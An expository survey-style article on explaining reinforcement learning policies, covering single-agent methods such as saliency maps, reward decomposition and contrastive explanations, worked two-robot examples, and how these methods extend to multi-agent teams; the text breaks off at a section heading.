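# Explaining reinforcement learning policies: methods for one agent and their use with several

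## What there is to explain, with one agent and with several

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. Researchers have trained agents this way to play Atari games, Go and StarCraft II, and to control robots. The strongest of these agents usually choose their actions with a deep neural network, and nobody can tell from the network's weights why, for example, a robot turned left. Explainable reinforcement learning is the search for ways to show people why an agent took an action, which moments mattered, and what the agent tends to do overall.

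Most methods in this field assume a single agent, but many environments contain several, such as cars on a road or robots in a warehouse. When several learning agents share an environment, each one's actions depend partly on the others, and it isn't obvious which single-agent explanations still apply.

### The single-agent problem

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of arriving in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s, a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma \le 1$ that usually makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The policy $\pi$ is the rule the agent uses to pick an action, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of picking action $a$ in state $s$.

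Many explanations rest on one further quantity, the action value $Q$. It is the total future reward to expect after taking a given action in a given state and then following the policy. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as an equation that refers back to itself:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q^{\pi}(s',a')$$

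$Q^{\pi}$ is the reward now plus the discounted value of what follows, averaged over the states that might come next and the actions the policy might take there. The superscript $\pi$ marks the policy, because an action's value depends on what the agent will do afterwards.

Some agents compute action values. A deep Q-network, for example, estimates $Q$ for every available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Other training methods adjust the policy directly, and the resulting agent need not compute action values. Explaining such an agent's choice by comparing action values requires estimating them separately, and the explanation is only as accurate as those estimates.

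The agent may also see only part of the state. The part it sees is called its observation, and the model becomes a partially observable Markov decision process. For example, a robot with a camera observes the room in front of it, but the state also includes the room behind it.

Explanations differ in when they are made and how much they cover. A post hoc explanation is made after training and doesn't change the policy. Intrinsic interpretability means building the policy in a readable form from the start, for example as a small decision tree, so that it serves as its own explanation. A local explanation covers a single decision, while a global one covers the whole policy. An explanation can be classified in both ways. For example, a heat map of the pixels that influenced one move in a video game is post hoc and local. A surrogate policy, a readable copy of a trained network, is post hoc and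 global, though a reader can also trace a single decision through it.

Post hoc explanations may be wrong about the policy, a risk that built-in explanations avoid. How closely an explanation matches what the policy actually does is usually called its fidelity. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of systems that learn from human-written rationales to put an agent's actions into words. These systems can produce sentences that sound right but aren't valid, and any trust users place in them has no basis in how the agent decides. A surrogate tree has a milder form of this problem because the user is still reading a copy of the policy.

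### What the literature covers

Milani and colleagues divide the single-agent work by the part of the learning problem it explains. "Feature importance" explanations identify the parts of the state that affected the choice of a single action. "Learning process and MDP" explanations point to influential training experiences or to components of the decision process, such as the reward. "Policy-level" explanations describe long-term behaviour through abstraction or representative examples. Milani and colleagues considered only techniques developed for a single agent, and only published work whose authors named explainability or interpretability as a goal. They drew a representative sample of 49 papers from 92 candidates.

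The categories in this division can overlap. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) objects that a policy written as a program falls under feature importance, although it also explains long-term behaviour. It instead sorts methods by whether they target the agent model, reward, state or task. Surveys also classify decision-tree policies differently. Milani and colleagues place them under feature importance, while Cheng and colleagues give them a separate "model-level" class. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) treats them as explanations of the policy, arguing that the readable policy is the main product and the explanation of any one action follows from it. This reason seems sound, but the choice hardly matters to a user, since the tree explains both the policy and its individual actions.

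Saulières covers over 250 papers, far more than the others, with a selection that runs to 2024. The survey classifies methods by what they explain and how. It counts 176 works that explain the policy, 90 that explain single actions and only 13 that explain a particular sequence of events. The first figure overstates the work on explaining policies. According to remarks in the survey, some 30 of the 176 works pursued performance or generalization and were included because their policies or models happen to be readable. Even without them, works that explain the policy far outnumber those that explain a sequence of events. Saulières suspects that the field inherited this gap from work on classifiers, where the only things to explain are a single decision and the whole model.

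Few of the methods in these counts deal with several agents. Saulières found one multi-agent method among the 17 that copy a policy into a decision tree, and two among the nine that copy it into a graph. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (Krajna, Brcic and colleagues, 2022) used the number of agents as one of its headings for sorting methods, and claimed that earlier overviews had covered only single agents. Most of the multi-agent work has appeared since then, and surveys devoted to it have begun to appear.

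*From Individual Decisions to Team Emergence*, a 2025 survey of explanation for cooperative teams, divides the subject into four levels: the behaviour of individuals, the mechanisms by which they interact, the emergence of a team strategy, and the performance of the whole system. Nearly all of the single-agent literature, as Milani and colleagues divide it, fits into the lowest level. The survey covers only cooperation, so neither scheme covers agents with opposed interests.

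Researchers who build multi-agent explanations describe the same imbalance. In *Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 research summary, Boggess notes that most work still assumes a single agent. Boggess aims to summarize teams' policies and answer users' questions about them, with separate methods for teams under one controller and teams whose members act separately. Subagdja and Tan, whose method MEASE explains a team through recurring joint sequences of action, wrote in 2026 that most current methods still explain individual decisions and overlook joint strategies and coordination over time. If they are right, teams most need explanations of sequences, the topic with the fewest works (13) in the single-agent literature.

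The field looks simpler to a user than it does in its taxonomies, because each question has a family of methods that answers it.

| The user's question | Family of method for one agent | What several agents add |
|---|---|---|
| What in the observation led to this action? | Feature attribution: a score for how much each part of the observation affected the action | Did a teammate's position or message count? |
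| Why this action and not that one? | Contrastive explanation: a comparison of the expected results of both | What would the others have done? |
| Which moments decided the outcome? | Critical-state methods: disturb single steps and measure the loss | Whose action at that moment? |
| Which experiences taught it this? | Influence of training data: remove an experience and measure the change | Whose experiences, if the agents trained together? |
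| What does it do in general? | Policy summary: selected episodes, or a graph of abstract states (groups of states that share the same features) | Who does which task, in what order and with whom? |
| Can I read the whole rule? | Surrogate policy, or a policy readable by design | One rule for each agent, or one for the team? |
| What does the network represent? | Analysis of the network's internal activity | Does it represent the other agents? |
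| Who earned the reward? | The question does not arise | Shapley value: an agent's average marginal contribution over all orders in which the agents could join |

### The several-agent problem

The model for several agents is the Markov game. There is still one state, but each agent $i$ has its own set of actions and its own reward function $R_i$, and the transition function $T(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$ depends on every agent's action. The game is fully cooperative if all agents share one reward function and competitive if one agent's gain is another's loss, and many games lie in between. According to *Part 3. A Collective Survey of MARL*, in the documentation of the software library MARLlib, agents in strictly cooperative games receive only the team's reward, so the learning method has to work out which agents helped earn it.

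The policies of all agents taken together form the joint policy, which can take two forms. Under central control, one policy takes the whole state as input and chooses the actions of all agents at once. The controller is a single agent whose "action" is a list with one entry per robot, so in principle the methods in the middle column of the table apply to it. In practice, the number of possible lists grows exponentially with the number of robots. Five robots with six actions each give the controller 7,776 joint actions in every state, and a chart comparing the values of that many alternatives is too large to be a useful explanation. This growth is why Grupen, Omidshafiei and colleagues, in the 2022 workshop paper *Concept-based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, called interpreting several agents over time combinatorially more complex than interpreting single, static decisions.

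Under decentralized execution, each agent acts on its own partial observation, even if the agents were trained together. A common arrangement is to train them jointly, with access to all information, and then have each act alone. Value decomposition methods do this by splitting the team's joint action value into one part for each agent, as *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. For an agent to act well alone, its part only has to rank its own actions in the order that suits the team. The values in that part need not equal any expected reward, so a bar chart of them looks like a chart of action values but may not be one.

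### Folding the other agents into the environment

A short piece of algebra provides most of the justification for applying single-agent methods to one member of a group.

Suppose that every agent except $i$ keeps its policy fixed. Write $a_{-i}$ for the actions of these other agents, and $\pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)$ for the probability that they choose those actions in state $s$. Agent $i$'s transition probability is then the game's, averaged over the others' actions:

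$$\bar{T}_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\; T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

Its reward averages in the same way:

$$\bar{R}_i(s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\; R_i(s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

These two functions define a proper Markov decision process. For any state and action, the game's transition probabilities add up to 1 over the next states, and the weights $\pi_{-i}$ add up to 1 over the others' actions, so the averaged probabilities also add up to 1. Both functions depend only on the present state and agent $i$'s own action, because the others' actions have been summed over. The definition requires nothing more, so agent $i$ faces an ordinary single-agent problem. Its action values obey the equation given earlier with $\bar{T}_i$ and $\bar{R}_i$ in place of $T$ and $R$, and any explanation method that needs only a decision process and a policy can run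 on it unchanged. Algorithms that copy each agent into its own decision tree, independently of the rest, use this step.

With five robots and six actions each, the sum has 1,296 terms for every state, but we can avoid computing it by running the simulator with the other agents in it. Each next state is then a sample from the averaged process, and many explanation methods need only samples.

The algebra is exact, but it changes what an explanation means. A small example makes this visible.

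Two robots, A and B, work at an accident site. Robot A can either help lift an obstacle, which earns the team a reward of 10 but needs both robots, or put out a fire alone, which earns the team 4. Robot B lifts with probability $p$ and otherwise waits. The task lasts one step, so there is no later reward to discount.

| | B lifts | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A lifts | 10 | 0 |
| A puts out the fire | 4 | 4 |

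If B is treated as part of the environment, lifting is worth $10 \times p + 0 \times (1 - p) = 10p$ to A, and the fire is worth 4 whatever B does. A should therefore lift only if $p$ exceeds 0.4. When $p$ is 0.9, lifting is worth 9, and A's choice to lift can be explained by saying "because lifting is worth more, 9 against 4". When $p$ is 0.3, lifting is worth only 3 and the same explanation is false, although only B has changed.

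So "A lifts because lifting is worth more" is true only relative to B's policy, and an accurate explanation has to add "given that B lifts nine times in ten". A single-agent explanation also rests on an assumption about later behaviour, because every action value does, but there the behaviour is that of the agent the user is asking about. Here the assumption is about a different agent, and A's network need not contain any explicit record of it. The value 9 is also an average that A never actually receives, since it gets either 10 or nothing. To a user who sees only the folded problem, a failed lift looks like bad luck with the obstacle, when in fact B waited.

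Another problem would remain even if every explanation came with its clause. Suppose training has left the pair in the habit that B always waits and A always puts out the fire. With B waiting, the fire is worth 4 to A and lifting is worth 0, so A is right to choose the fire. With A at the fire, the team gets 4 whether B lifts or waits, so B has no reason to change. Both explanations are correct, but neither shows that the team would gain 6 more if both agents lifted together. Folding answers questions about one agent's choice against a fixed background. Whether that background is any good is a question about the joint policy, which single-agent answers may not settle, however many there are.

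### When the step holds

The derivation assumed that the other agents keep their policies fixed. This is easy to arrange after training by freezing their networks. The assumption fails during training, because all the agents are learning and the averaged process that each one faces keeps changing. It also fails if somebody updates B after deployment. If retraining B lowers $p$ from 0.9 to 0.3, every stored explanation of A's lifting goes out of date, even though A has not changed. Opponents that adapt to what they see are even harder to handle, because their future policy depends on what A does now.

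The derivation also assumed that the others' actions depend only on the present state. Many trained agents have memory, usually a recurrent network that carries a summary of the past from step to step. Suppose the robots try repeatedly, and B lifts with probability 0.9 until a lift fails, then never lifts again. Before the failure, an attempt to lift is worth 9 to A on that step. Afterwards it is worth 0, although the obstacle and the fire look the same. An average of the two values would be wrong in both cases. If we replace $s$ with the pair of $s$ and B's memory, the process is Markov again. This change is easy to make mathematically, but it makes A's choice much harder to explain, because the reason for it may now be a vector of numbers inside another robot, which A cannot observe and a person cannot interpret.

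When A does not see the whole state, the folded problem is partially observable, and the relevant value of an action is its average over the states consistent with A's observations, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose B lifts with probability 0.9 when its battery is full and 0.1 when it is low, that the battery is full half the time, and that A cannot see it. A then expects B to lift half the time, so lifting is worth 5, and A lifts. If the battery was in fact low, lifting was worth 1 and the fire 4, so the choice would look like a mistake if it were evaluated using the full state, even though it was correct given what A could observe. Both calculations are legitimate, but an explanation of why A lifted should use the one based on A's observations. The other agents' policies affect both what those agents will do next and which hidden states are likely given what A has seen so far.

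The other agents may also see only part of the state. This is not a problem by itself as long as they have no memory, because one can average over their possible observations and actions.

Finally, the sum weights the others' actions by the same probabilities whichever action agent $i$ takes. This is right when the agents choose separately, but it can be wrong when a central controller chooses for them. Suppose the controller tosses a coin each round. On heads, both robots lift, and on tails, A puts out the fire and B waits. B lifts half the time, so the folding formula makes lifting worth 5 to A, even though B lifts whenever A does and the team then gets 10. Adding the coin to the state corrects this, making lifting worth 10 after heads and 0 after tails. But a user who asks, after tails, why A did not lift could still mean two things. The user may be asking about A's action alone, with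 B still waiting, in which case lifting would have earned 0. Or the user may be asking why the controller didn't have both robots lift, which would have earned the team 10 instead of 4.

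## Explaining one action by what the agent observed

The usual way to explain a single action is to show which parts of the observation affected it. For an agent that acts on images, the result is a saliency map, which is a heat map laid over the image. Its brightest regions mark the parts of the image that had the most effect on the policy's output. The simplest method requires only a trained policy and the ability to run it again on an altered image.

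### Blur, run again, measure the change

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) developed the procedure in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, using actor-critic agents that play Atari games. Each agent has an actor output that gives the policy and a critic output that estimates future reward. Making a map of one decision takes five steps.

1. Take the current frame, shrunk to 80 by 80 grey pixels.
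2. Pick a pixel $(i, j)$ and blur the region around it, fading smoothly into the untouched image.
3. Run the policy on the altered frame, leaving all earlier frames as they were.
4. Score how far the output moved.
5. Repeat for every fifth pixel across and down, which takes about 256 runs, and stretch the grid of scores back over the full frame.

The score in step 4 is

$$S_{\pi}(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \rVert^2$$

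Here $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames up to time $t$, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with the last frame blurred around $(i,j)$. The function $\pi_u$ gives the network's logits, one number per action, which its final step turns into probabilities. Replacing the logits with the critic's estimate gives a second map, which shows what affected the expected reward. Greydanus and colleagues chose blurring because a grey square painted over the ball would add new edges and colours, whereas a blur only makes the ball's position less certain.

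To check the maps, the researchers built agents whose reasons they already knew. They encoded an expert's move in a few pixels at the top of each frame and trained agents to copy the expert. Control agents got random values in the same pixels. Nobody could tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the maps clearly distinguished them in all three games. The maps also helped with debugging. Several partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents showed no response to the ghosts, so the researchers checked the reward and found that it included no penalty for being caught.

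The main alternative is to compute a gradient, the derivative of an output with respect to each input pixel. This takes much less computation than hundreds of runs, but it requires access to the network's weights. The gradient also measures the effect of tiny changes, including ones that no real image would undergo, and Greydanus and colleagues found the resulting maps hard to interpret. Cheng and colleagues list more elaborate versions, such as integrated gradients, which add up the derivative along a path from a blank reference input to the actual one.

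### Scoring only the chosen action

The formula above adds up changes across all the actions, so a region can score highly even if it has little to do with the action the agent took. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a chess position in which White's best move is a bishop move that traps Black's rook and queen. White's own queen plays no part in the tactic, but the earlier method marks it as important because deleting it changes the values of all the moves. The method also marks one black pawn, because deleting it makes a different bishop move more attractive.

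Their method, SARFA, combines two quantities. Let $\hat a$ be the chosen action, $s$ the state and $s'$ the state with one feature removed. The first quantity, specificity, is the drop in the chosen action's share of the total when a softmax turns the action values into shares:

$$\Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a), \qquad P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}$$

The second, relevance, checks whether the removal reshuffled the other actions. Leave out $\hat a$, compute the shares of the remaining actions before and after, and let $D_{KL}$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which is zero when they are identical. Then

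$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

The final score $S$ is a harmonic mean, so it is low if either part is low.

The table compares the two formulas when three actions are worth 2, 1 and 0 and the agent takes the first. These values serve as logits in the older formula.

| Effect of removing the feature | New values | Older score | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|
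| Every action loses 1 | 1, 0, −1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| The chosen action loses 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.62 |
| The second action gains 2 | 2, 3, 0 | 2 | 0.55 |

The first row is the white queen's case, and SARFA handles it well. If the numbers are logits, the older score is 1.5 even though the change leaves every action's probability the same. The third row resembles the pawn's case, and here SARFA lowers the score only a little, although Puri and colleagues wanted such features to score low. It isn't obvious that they should, because the feature was suppressing the second action, and the agent would switch to that action if the feature were removed. The feature is therefore quite relevant to why the agent chose this move over the other, though irrelevant to why the move is good.

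### Testing what people read into the maps

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, asked whether researchers had drawn true conclusions from saliency maps. They collected 46 claims from 11 papers. In all 46, researchers took bright regions to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained the agent's behaviour. The researchers gave further experimental evidence for only three of the claims.

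Atrey and colleagues then tested three such claims experimentally. They used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets an experimenter set a game's state directly. If the experimenter moves a brick in the state and the game redraws the screen, the result is an image the game can produce, unlike a blurred one. They made three kinds of map (gradient, blurring and masking of whole objects) for agents trained on Breakout and Amidar.

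The first claim was that Breakout agents learn to aim at tunnels. In Breakout the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a tunnel through the wall lets the ball score repeatedly from above. Maps often highlight the tunnel. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels in general, the bright region should follow the tunnel when the brick pattern moves sideways. Instead, the region faded when the bricks moved left and grew stronger when they moved right. Reflecting the bricks, ball and paddle together did not preserve the bright region either.

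In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's character, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide it through the maze. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways, such as freezing it or making it count down. All four changes reduced the reward, by different amounts, but the score's brightness followed nearly the same pattern over time as before. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in brightness ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and only one was statistically significant.

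The third claim was that enemies become more salient as they approach. For the five enemies tested, the observed correlations between distance and salience were weak and differed in sign. When the experimenters changed the enemies' positions directly, the correlations shrank to between −0.063 and 0.039.

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses about an agent but can't establish them. The evidence supports this, though it comes from two games and one training algorithm. It counts mainly against people's interpretations of the maps. In Amidar, tampering with the score made the agent play worse, so the map correctly highlighted the score as important, but it couldn't show what the agent used the score for.

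Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, objected that Atrey's tests still relied on people inspecting maps by hand, and ran automatic checks on five methods in four games. One check scrambles the network's weights layer by layer, starting at the output, because a map that stays the same can't depend on what the network learned. Scrambling the output layer changed the maps of Greydanus and colleagues only a little. It changed them far more once the score counted only the chosen action, which supports Puri's criticism.

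The other check hides the whole image, uncovers the most salient pixels first and measures how fast the output for the original action recovers. When the image was covered in black, SARFA was best in three of the four games at finding what made the chosen action better than the alternatives. When it was covered in random noise, every method did poorly on this measure, and in two games randomly generated maps beat them all. When SARFA used noise as its own perturbation, it did well again with the noise covering but poorly with the black one. A saliency map therefore shows sensitivity to a particular kind of perturbation, which the person making the map has to choose.

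Saliency maps are still used largely as an exploratory tool. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies only two earlier studies that analysed them quantitatively and systematically. One found that agents' maps moved closer to human gaze during training, but this doesn't establish that the maps are faithful to the agent.

### Applying the procedure to one member of a team

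The procedure is the same for one agent in a team. The analyst alters the agent's observation, runs its policy and scores the change in its output. The other agents don't have to act, because the test ends at that output. The observation now includes teammates, opponents and perhaps messages, so blanking out a whole teammate gives a score for how much that teammate affected the agent's output.

SARFA needs more care with value decomposition, which gives each agent values that only have to rank its actions correctly (see the previous section). SARFA's shares also depend on the gaps between values. For example, doubling every value in the second row of the table would raise $\Delta p$ from 0.45 to 0.76 without changing the agent's choices.

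A larger risk is that people will draw the wrong conclusion from the score. A bright teammate means that the policy is sensitive to the teammate's position, not that the teammate caused the outcome. Either can be true without the other. If robot A from the previous section always lifts, whatever it sees, its map is blank over B, even though the team gets 10 or nothing depending on whether B lifts. If there are instead two fires worth 4 each, B is waiting, and A always goes to the fire farther from B, then A's map is bright over B, even though the team gets 4 whichever fire A goes to.

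Measuring a teammate's effect on the outcome requires changing what it does and letting the game continue. *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System* (2024) describes a method that randomizes an agent's actions and measures the change in reward. Even for a single agent, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) give features separate scores for behaviour and for outcomes in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*. According to *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), no earlier work had examined whether an agent's influence on its co-players' policies corresponds to changes in expected reward.

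Several groups have built the explanation into the policy. One approach uses attention, a network component that weights each input before combining them. In *Visual explanation in MARL*, a research summary, Itaya starts from an existing multi-agent method in which all agents share the critic's attention component. He adds a separate attention component to each agent's actor, so that each agent's decisions come with their own weights.

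*Interpretability for Conditional Coordinated Behavior in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows how researchers use such weights. An agent collecting objects on its left gave a weight of 0.062 to another agent on its right. After the experimenters placed seven objects on the right, beyond the first agent's field of view, the weight doubled to 0.124 and the agent moved to the right with the other agent. The proposed explanation is that the other agent had become a competitor for the same objects. This is plausible, and changing the environment is a better test than looking at a single map, but the new objects alone could have drawn the agent to the right. Moving only the other agent would separate the two explanations.

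Messages can be treated similarly when the team's policy is a graph network, with agents as nodes and communication channels as links. *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) reports that existing methods for explaining these networks could potentially identify the channels that most influence the team's decisions. In policies that use attention, training the network to concentrate its attention weights on fewer channels improved the explanations.

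Li, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting multi-agent reinforcement learning decisions via key feature activation*, replace the usual policy network with one that represents states and actions as vectors and connects them through linear combinations that a person can inspect. They report that agents with the new network outperformed the originals in simulation. If that holds up elsewhere, making a policy readable need not reduce its performance, but anyone with an already trained team would have to retrain it to get these explanations.

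### Memory, single steps and impossible observations

Step 3 of the procedure leaves the earlier frames unchanged, so the map can't show anything that the agent remembers. Greydanus and colleagues found that their Pong agent hardly responded to the ball while positioning its paddle. They attributed this to the game being predictable, but their agents have memory, and an agent that had already stored the ball's course might produce the same map. In a team, this problem arises whenever a teammate goes out of sight. If A saw B turn a corner five steps ago and is now heading for the meeting point, the reason isn't in the current frame. One could blur the frame from five steps ago and replay everything since, but this would require a new set of runs for each past frame. Greydanus and colleagues instead tried shrinking the memory vector by 1%. The policy reacted most just before the ball reached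 the paddle, but they noted that any disturbance might have its greatest effect then. The test also doesn't show what the memory contains.

Maps of single decisions also miss patterns over time. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Shawon, Liu and Siddiqua, 2025) presents PEIM, which addresses this by showing each agent's recent decisions and the features that influenced them. On trained StarCraft teams, PEIM helped identify individual habits such as fleeing, and joint tactics such as focus fire, where several units attack the same target. One can see such joint tactics only by comparing several agents' decisions.

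Mi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, object that feature attributions usually cover single steps and struggle with long-term patterns. They trained simulated prey that lost a point for each collision with a predator, received a small penalty for moving and earned nothing for grouping together. The prey still formed herds. Using SHAP, an attribution method based on Shapley values, the researchers found that the nearest predator's position had the most effect on how a prey turned, but this doesn't explain why the prey formed herds.

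Mi and colleagues then retrained the prey without certain inputs. The prey still herded without their neighbours' orientations, but not without relative positions. Mi and colleagues treat this as causal confirmation of the attributions, but retraining produces a new policy. The result shows that prey can learn to herd without orientations, not whether the original prey used them.

Their main tool, the Agent Response Map, places a virtual prey, invisible to all the others, at every point in the space and records what the policy would do there. The turning command flips sharply along the line where the two nearest predators are equally far away, and real prey gather close to that line. On this account, the herd forms because many prey head for the same place, which a list of important features would not reveal.

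Removing information can also create observations that never occur in the game. Puri and colleagues had to restrict their comparison to moves that are legal both with and without the deleted chess piece. In a team, deleting B from A's camera image while B's messages keep arriving gives A a combination of inputs that never occurred in training. A's reaction may then have little to do with how it normally uses B's position.

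In the prey study, Mi and colleagues removed clues about the predator's direction by setting its relative position to (0, 0), which means that the predator is exactly where the prey is. But the simulation also fills empty slots with zeros when there are too few neighbours to report. With the altered input, the prey in the walled arena swirled in a stable pattern, as they do there when no predator is present, so the network may have responded to the input as if there were no predator.

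Accurate maps of every agent may still not explain the team's behavior. Suppose robot A starts lifting only when it sees robot B lifting, and B starts only when it sees A lifting. Each robot's map correctly highlights the other robot. But with these same policies, the robots could keep lifting together once they have started, or wait for each other indefinitely. The maps also can't show which robot depends more on the other, because each score is in the units of that agent's own network, so a score of 2 for A need not mean the same as a score of 2 for B.

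## Explaining an action by its expected results and its alternatives

A saliency map can show that a robot reacted to smoke, but not what the robot could expect to gain by turning away. Explaining that requires comparing the expected results of the chosen action with those of an alternative. Among single-agent works that explain an action by its expected outcomes, Saulières counted 16 that describe the outcomes as states and 10 as rewards.

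### One action value for each kind of reward

An action value is a single number, so it can hide a trade-off. If a racing agent swerves, the value of swerving doesn't show whether the agent was heading for the goal or avoiding a crash. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, therefore split the reward into meaningful kinds before training. If $C$ is the set of kinds, then

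$$R(s,a) = \sum_{c \in C} R_c(s,a), \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{c \in C} Q^{\pi}_c(s,a)$$

The second equation follows from the first because the expected total of a sum is the sum of the expected totals. To explain why the agent prefers $a_1$ to $a_2$, one subtracts the values kind by kind:

$$\Delta_c = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

Juozapaitis and colleagues call the list of differences a reward difference explanation and draw it as a bar chart.

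Suppose that a robot has to leave a burning building and prefers a long route to a short one.

| Kind of reward | Long route | Short route | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the exit | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Heat damage | −1 | −6 | +5 |
| Collisions | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| Smoke on the camera | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Time | −9 | −3 | −6 |
| Battery | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | +2 |

When there are many kinds of reward, a user may want a shorter answer, which Juozapaitis and colleagues call a minimal sufficient explanation. The method first adds up everything that favours the rejected action, which here is 6 + 1 = 7. It then finds the smallest set of advantages that outweighs this total. Heat damage and collisions are enough, because they add up to 8. Finally, it finds the smallest set of disadvantages that makes all of those advantages necessary. Time alone is enough, because it outweighs the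 5 that would remain without collisions. Smoke and battery can therefore be left out, and the explanation is that the long route avoids heat damage and collisions but takes more time.

Learning the separate values is harder than it looks. The obvious approach is to train each $Q_c$ on its own kind of reward, as an earlier method called HRA does. But each $Q_c$ then rests on the assumption that the agent will go on to do whatever is best for that one kind. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead pick the next action by the total,

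$$a^{+} = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_{c \in C} Q_c(s',a')$$

and move every $Q_c(s,a)$ towards $r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a^{+})$, where $r_c$ is the reward of kind $c$ just received. They adapted this rule from an algorithm for several agents by putting kinds of reward in the place of agents. They also proved that it converges to the correct separate values when the agent stores its values in a table. The proof doesn't cover neural networks.

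In a small grid world, their HRA agent stopped directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. The separate values showed that it did this because every move that didn't end the episode had an extra "gold" value, for gold that the agent never went to collect. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the new method produced an agent that landed safely. But near the landing pad, its choices depended mostly on the extra rewards that designers add to guide learning, such as one for low speed, and hardly at all on the penalty for crashing. A developer would want to know this, since the agent's choices are supposed to depend on the landing itself.

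These case studies by developers don't show that other people can use the charts. Milani and colleagues think such explanations may help laypeople see how a policy's objectives influence its decisions, but that further steps are needed before anyone can act on them. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) bases its explanations on HRA and includes a check that the agent learned about as well with the reward split as without. This check doesn't establish that the separate values are accurate, and inaccurate values were the weakness of HRA.

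The charts normally require someone to choose the kinds of reward before training. If the agent is already trained, one could freeze the policy and estimate each $Q_c$ from further runs. These runs would have to include actions the agent normally rejects, since the chart compares the chosen action with them.

The arithmetic is the same for one member of a team. In the two-robot example, the team's reward can be split into an obstacle part and a fire part. If B lifts nine times in ten, lifting is ahead by 9 on the obstacle and behind by 4 on the fire. A chart of these differences is correct, but none of its bars shows that the 9 depends on B's policy. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (2024) extends reward decomposition to cooperative teams whose joint action value is divided among the agents. Each agent's part of that value need not be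 an expected reward, even when it is split further by kind of reward.

### Simulating the alternative

Numerical rewards mean little to many users, even with labels. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that describes results in words instead. Its example is an agent crossing a grid with a forest, traps and a monster. A user might ask why the agent goes up and then right, instead of going right until it reaches a wall and then up. The method has four steps.

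1. Train classifiers that translate states into concepts, such as "next to a trap", and the results of actions into outcomes, such as "at the goal".
2. Turn the user's alternative into a policy. Its action values are $Q_f = Q_t + Q_I$, where $Q_t$ is what the agent learned and $Q_I$ is a bonus for the actions the user asked about. The bonus shrinks with the distance $d$ from the current state, by the factor $e^{-(d/\sigma)^2}$, so the agent gradually returns to its learned behaviour.
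3. Run both policies through a model of the environment for a set number of steps, taking the most likely next state each time.
4. Translate both paths into concepts and outcomes, and report those that only the agent's own path contains.

Giving a bonus for the user's actions, rather than forcing them, lets the simulated agent depart from the request when something else is worth much more. Simulating only the most likely next state is riskier, because an action that leads into a trap one time in ten will look safe. If B lifts nine times in ten, a simulation of A lifting will show B helping, and the user will never hear about failed lifts. Van der Waa and colleagues mention that one could instead build a chain with all the probabilities, which would avoid this problem.

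They showed 82 people pairs of example explanations for the grid and asked which one in each pair helped more. Participants tended to favour explanations that covered the whole policy and gave plenty of information. The researchers noted that the best single action was usually obvious in such a simple grid, so explaining it may have seemed trivial. The study measured only preference and didn't test whether anyone understood the agent better.

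*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) presents a method that shows when outcomes are expected to occur. For each action, the method learns the expected outcome at each future step, and it can do this for actions that the policy would not choose. A user can then compare two actions step by step. Because the predictions are expectations, even a one-in-ten chance of falling into a trap affects them.

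When other agents are present, the model in step 3 has to include them. A model learned from recorded play will reflect their behaviour, but it will be least reliable where the user's alternative leads to situations the team rarely met.

### A causal graph of what actions do

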